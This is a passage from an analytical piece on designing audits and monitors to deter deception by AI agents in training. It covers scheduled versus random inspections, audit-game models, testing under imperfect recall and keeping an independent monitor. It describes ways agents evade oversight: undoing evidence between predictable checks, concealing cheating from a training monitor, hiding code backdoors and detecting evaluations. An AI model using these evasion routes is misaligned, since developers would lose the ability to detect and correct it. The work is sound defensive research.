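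When u is 0.2, an agent that has finished none of the task still gains a little by lying, but one that has honestly finished a quarter of it does not. The developer runs fewer audits but accepts some deception in the least successful attempts. This is a bad tradeoff if most attempts fail completely.

Das and colleagues assume that when several false reports are equally profitable, people choose the ones that hurt the authority most. This worst-case assumption suits training, because a developer cannot predict which of several equally rewarded deceptions a policy will find. They also prove that adjusting the audit rates to the reports that arrive is no better than fixing the rates in advance. That result may not carry over to training, because it depends on each person being too small to affect the overall pattern of reports, and a single policy produces all the reports in a training run.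 The model also assumes that an audit never mistakes an honest report for a false one.

### Random and scheduled inspections within a task

The timing of a check matters most when the evidence can disappear. Suppose the developer can make four inspections during a 200-step task, and in each one a monitor compares the agent's files with its reports. The developer could inspect at steps 50, 100, 150 and 200, or give every step a 2% chance of inspection, which also averages four. A mixed plan has one inspection at the end and a 1.5% chance of another at each step. The table gives the detection probability for each plan if the monitor recognises any evidence present during an inspection.

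| Evidence of the deception | Four scheduled | Four random | One at the end, three random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appears at step 100 and remains | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Appears at step 190 and remains | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| Visible for 49 steps between scheduled inspections | 0% | 63% | 52% |
| Visible for 10 steps between scheduled inspections | 0% | 18% | 14% |

Scheduled inspections catch any deception still visible at the next inspection but miss whatever the agent undoes before then. If inspections happen at steps 50 and 100, an agent that fakes a result at step 51 and restores the file by step 99 keeps its reward. The policy can learn to do this from its rewards without knowing the schedule. Random inspections leave no such gap, but they are less likely to catch deception near the end of an episode, when few steps remain in the detection window.

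With d* at 1/3, the mixed plan removes the incentive for any deception whose evidence lasts to the end or stays visible for at least 27 steps.

If all evidence lasted to the end of the episode, the developer could replace the four inspections in every episode with one final audit on slightly more than a third of episodes. This would reach break-even for deception at any step, provided the developer withheld the reward until the audit finished. A log that the agent cannot edit preserves more evidence, so spending on the log can greatly reduce the inspection needed. Early inspections are still necessary when the harm happens before the end. If the agent deletes a customer's database, a final audit can correct the reward but cannot restore the database, so the developer should place a check before the deletion.

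When records are long, the developer also has to choose which steps to read. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark for finding the decisions by software agents that a user should verify. One part covers requirements that are missing from the instructions but can be inferred from evidence in the code. Another contains substitutions that change what the software does. A third uses real exchanges between users and agents. Human reviewers checked its labels, which mark where verification was needed and how critical it was.

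In the earlier example of a 1,000-step record with evidence in a single step, a monitor that read ten random steps had a 1% chance of finding it. If a program chooses the ten steps instead and includes the one with the evidence 40% of the time, the detection probability exceeds the break-even point of 1/3. But training then also rewards deceptions whose evidence the program tends not to select. A developer could set aside part of the budget to review a few randomly chosen records in full and estimate how often the program misses the step with the evidence.

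### Drunk-driving checkpoints in India

A field experiment in Rajasthan, India, tested whether enforcement should be predictable. Researchers randomly assigned 123 of 183 police stations to run breath-test checkpoints (J-PAL, *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*). Some stations kept their checkpoint at the best location, while others rotated it among three locations (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*). The researchers also randomly varied the intensity of the checks.

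Where the police rotated the checkpoints, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths at night by 25%. Checkpoints that stayed in one place made no statistically significant difference. These reductions cover a two-month crackdown and the six weeks after it, according to the trial's registration, Banerjee (2017), *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*. Drivers learned where the checkpoints were and changed their behaviour. The researchers modelled that learning and calculated that half of the checks should take place on roads that had less drunk driving beforehand.

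This is compatible with the case for concentrated coverage, because the Indian drivers could change roads more easily than the citizens in Eeckhout and colleagues' model could change eye colour. Concentrating checks on the worst road is less useful if offenders can move to the next one, so the choice between the two strategies depends on how easily misconduct can move. A policy cannot choose its tasks but can change its methods, so a developer can concentrate checks on certain tasks but should spread them over different forms of deception.

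Banerjee and colleagues modelled the drivers as solving a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results which one is best. Policy training also works by trial and error, but the drivers remembered checkpoints and could talk to one another, so we can't use the size of the Indian effect to estimate the size of an effect in training.

A monitor that rotates between forms of deception also has to rotate faster than the policy learns. Suppose it can look for only one of three forms at a time, and always finds that one. If it looks for the same form every time, training favours the other two. If it chooses at random in each episode, it catches each form a third of the time, which is exactly the break-even rate. If it instead spends 100 updates on each form in turn, the average detection rate is still a third, but each form goes unmonitored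 for 200 updates at a time. In a comparison with honesty alone, that is long enough for the form's share to grow from 1% to more than 99%. The next 100 updates, when the monitor looks for that form, bring it back to 1%, and the cycle repeats.

Predictable audits are less of a problem when they cover everything, as in the Indonesian road programme, where announced audits still reduced missing spending. When audits cover only some cases and follow a fixed rule, the policy can learn from its rewards where deception is safe. Wang and colleagues found that random audits improved their model about as much per audit as targeted ones, so a developer may lose little by auditing at random.

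The random choice also has to stay hidden. In the audit procedure that Agarwal and colleagues propose, the program decides which unflagged answers to review only after the solver has answered and the auditor has given its verdict, and neither model sees the decision. If a training program chose episodes for audit in advance and turned on slower, more detailed logging for them, the policy could learn to treat the delay as a cue to be honest.

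### Tests that look like deployment

An AI system that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study what testing can achieve if the system cannot tell tests from real use and does not remember earlier tests, a condition they call *imperfect recall*. A developer could create this condition by running identical copies of the system or by resetting it each time.

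In their model, the system is either aligned with the developer or misaligned, and the developer does not know which. The system faces the same choice, to act well or badly, in every test and in deployment. The developer gains G if a deployed system acts well and loses 1 if it acts badly. A misaligned system gains R by acting badly in deployment and loses 1 by acting well. Tests have no direct payoff, and a system that is never deployed gets 0.

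If the misaligned system recognises tests, it passes them all and then acts badly, so the tests are worthless. Under imperfect recall, it must use the same probability of acting well, γ, in every test and in deployment. Suppose the developer deploys only systems that pass all N tests. The misaligned system's expected payoff is

γ^N × [(1 − γ)R − γ]

because it must pass every test before it can gain anything. Its best choice is

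γ = N / (N + 1) × R / (R + 1)

When R is 1, a misaligned system facing one test acts well, and is therefore deployed, 25% of the time. Its chance of deployment falls to about 5% with three tests and 0.04% with ten. An aligned system always passes. Chen and colleagues call this the *screening* effect.

The same uncertainty also improves behaviour in deployment, which is called the *disciplining* effect. If R is 4, a misaligned system would rather be deployed than rejected as long as it has to behave well less than 80% of the time. A developer that gains as much from a good action as it loses from a bad one could then benefit from deploying even a misaligned system. Unlike screening, the full disciplining effect requires the developer to commit to a deployment rule in advance.

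Chen and colleagues also consider systems that pick up imperfect clues about whether a task is real. Screening still works almost perfectly if the developer is committed and runs enough tests. If the system remembers its earlier tests, a committed developer can get similar results by randomizing the number of tests. This method fails without commitment, because the developer must sometimes deploy a system that may be misaligned and, if it is, will certainly act badly.

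The model describes a system that plans ahead and whose tests affect its deployment but not its weights. It still applies to audits during training, because a policy that can distinguish audited from unaudited episodes can learn to behave differently in each. Hiding the difference may be the hardest part in practice. Hochberg cites research showing that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. A long task gives a language model many chances to detect that a website, a customer or a company's files are artificial.

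### Keeping one monitor out of training

A developer must also decide whether to use every monitor to set rewards. Hochberg proposes keeping one independent and comparing it with the monitor used in training. In the earlier example, the training monitor's flags fell from 29% of episodes to 3% as the model learned to hide its cheating. An independent monitor that is equally good at spotting overt cheating, but catches 60% of concealed cheating instead of 10%, would flag 30% of episodes at first and 18% at the end. If cheating had disappeared, both rates would have fallen to zero.

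These are calculations from assumed detection rates, not measurements of real monitors. They follow from a simple formula for the expected gap between the two monitors:

(d′_K − d_K) × κ

where d′_K and d_K are the chances that the independent and the training monitor detect concealed cheating, and κ is the share of episodes that contain it. Here the gap is 0.5 × 30%, or 15 percentage points.

To test whether a gap is real, Hochberg has both monitors examine the same randomly chosen episodes and counts those that only one of them flags. Without concealed cheating, each monitor should flag about half of these. If the independent monitor flags significantly more than half, the model is probably hiding something. The table shows how many episodes the test needs for an 80% chance of detecting concealment once overt cheating has disappeared. Hochberg gives the figures in the first row, and the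 others come from the same formula.

| Episodes with concealed cheating | Independent monitor catches 60% | Independent monitor catches 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 48 | 175 |
| 5% | about 290 | about 1,050 |
| 1% | about 1,400 | about 5,300 |

With 200 careful reviews a day, a developer could detect widespread concealment in an afternoon, but would need a week to detect a 1% rate, even with the better monitor. In Hochberg's example, a sample of 200 episodes becomes large enough to detect concealed cheating shortly before it overtakes overt cheating, and a sample of 500 does so considerably earlier. Testing groups of tasks separately also helps, because concealed cheating is likely to be more common on tasks the model expects to fail.

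The test can give false reassurance if the policy's way of evading the training monitor also works on the independent one. In that case, d′_K equals d_K even though the cheating continues. Models trained against one detector have evaded others, so the independent monitor should use different evidence rather than be a second copy of the same kind of monitor. For example, if the training monitor reads the agent's reasoning, the independent one could use the results of hidden tests.

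The test can also raise a false alarm. If 10% of episodes contain overt cheating and the independent monitor is better at spotting it, the monitors will disagree even if the model hides nothing. The developer has to measure both monitors' error rates on episodes with known answers before relying on the comparison.

A monitor kept independent of training adds nothing to the detection probability during training. Suppose two monitors each catch 30% of concealed cheating, and whether one misses a case doesn't depend on whether the other does. Together they catch 51%, enough to pass a d* of 1/2, which neither could reach alone. But if 40% of the cheating is invisible to both and each still catches 30% overall, they catch only 45% together, and adding more monitors that miss the same 40% can't raise the total above 60%.

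Hochberg mentions an experiment in which a model learned to hide backdoors in code from a monitor that read the code, and from another that also read the model's reasoning. When the researchers trained against both monitors together, the model's reasoning no longer helped it evade them. Combining monitors can be worthwhile, but a developer who trains against every monitor has no independent way to check whether the training worked.

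### Dividing the budget in different situations

Suppose the developer in the opening example reserves 50 of the 200 daily audits for an independent check, which is about the number needed to detect widespread concealment. That leaves 150 for training. If an audit recognises a share a of deceptions, those audits can bring at most

150 × a / d*

episodes to break-even, provided a is at least as large as d*. The developer would cover slightly fewer to leave a margin. The table applies this formula to four kinds of task, with invented but plausible recognition rates.

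| Tasks | Deceptions an audit recognises | d* | Episodes protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short tasks | 100% | 0.33 | 450 |
| Long tasks | 80% | 0.5 | 240 |
| Long tasks, some hiding | 55% | 0.5 | 165 |
| Long tasks, effective hiding | 40% | 0.5 | 0 |

If every deception did the same harm, the developer should protect the short tasks first, because each audit there protects nearly twice as many episodes. Long tasks should come first if a deception on them does at least twice as much harm, as it easily could when the agent controls live systems. The developer also needs to check each irreversible action before the agent takes it, even if that leaves fewer audits for deterrence, because lowering the average rate of deception is not enough protection for such actions.

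Longer tasks are harder to protect on a fixed budget because the model fails more often, which raises d*, and because reviewers recognise deception less often. Better logs and final tests can raise the recognition rate, which lets the same number of audits protect more episodes. If the rate rose from 40% to 80%, the number of protected episodes for the long tasks in the last row would rise from 0 to 240.

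When the model has learned to hide its deception, the relevant recognition rate is the one for the kind of deception the monitor is least likely to catch. Once this rate falls below d*, more audits of the same kind cannot make honesty more rewarding than deception, even if the developer audits every episode. In the last row, the budget for the 150 audits would be better spent on finding and repairing the flaws that let deception earn a reward, or on developing a monitor that uses different evidence. Until one of those succeeds, it is safest to leave the affected tasks out of training.
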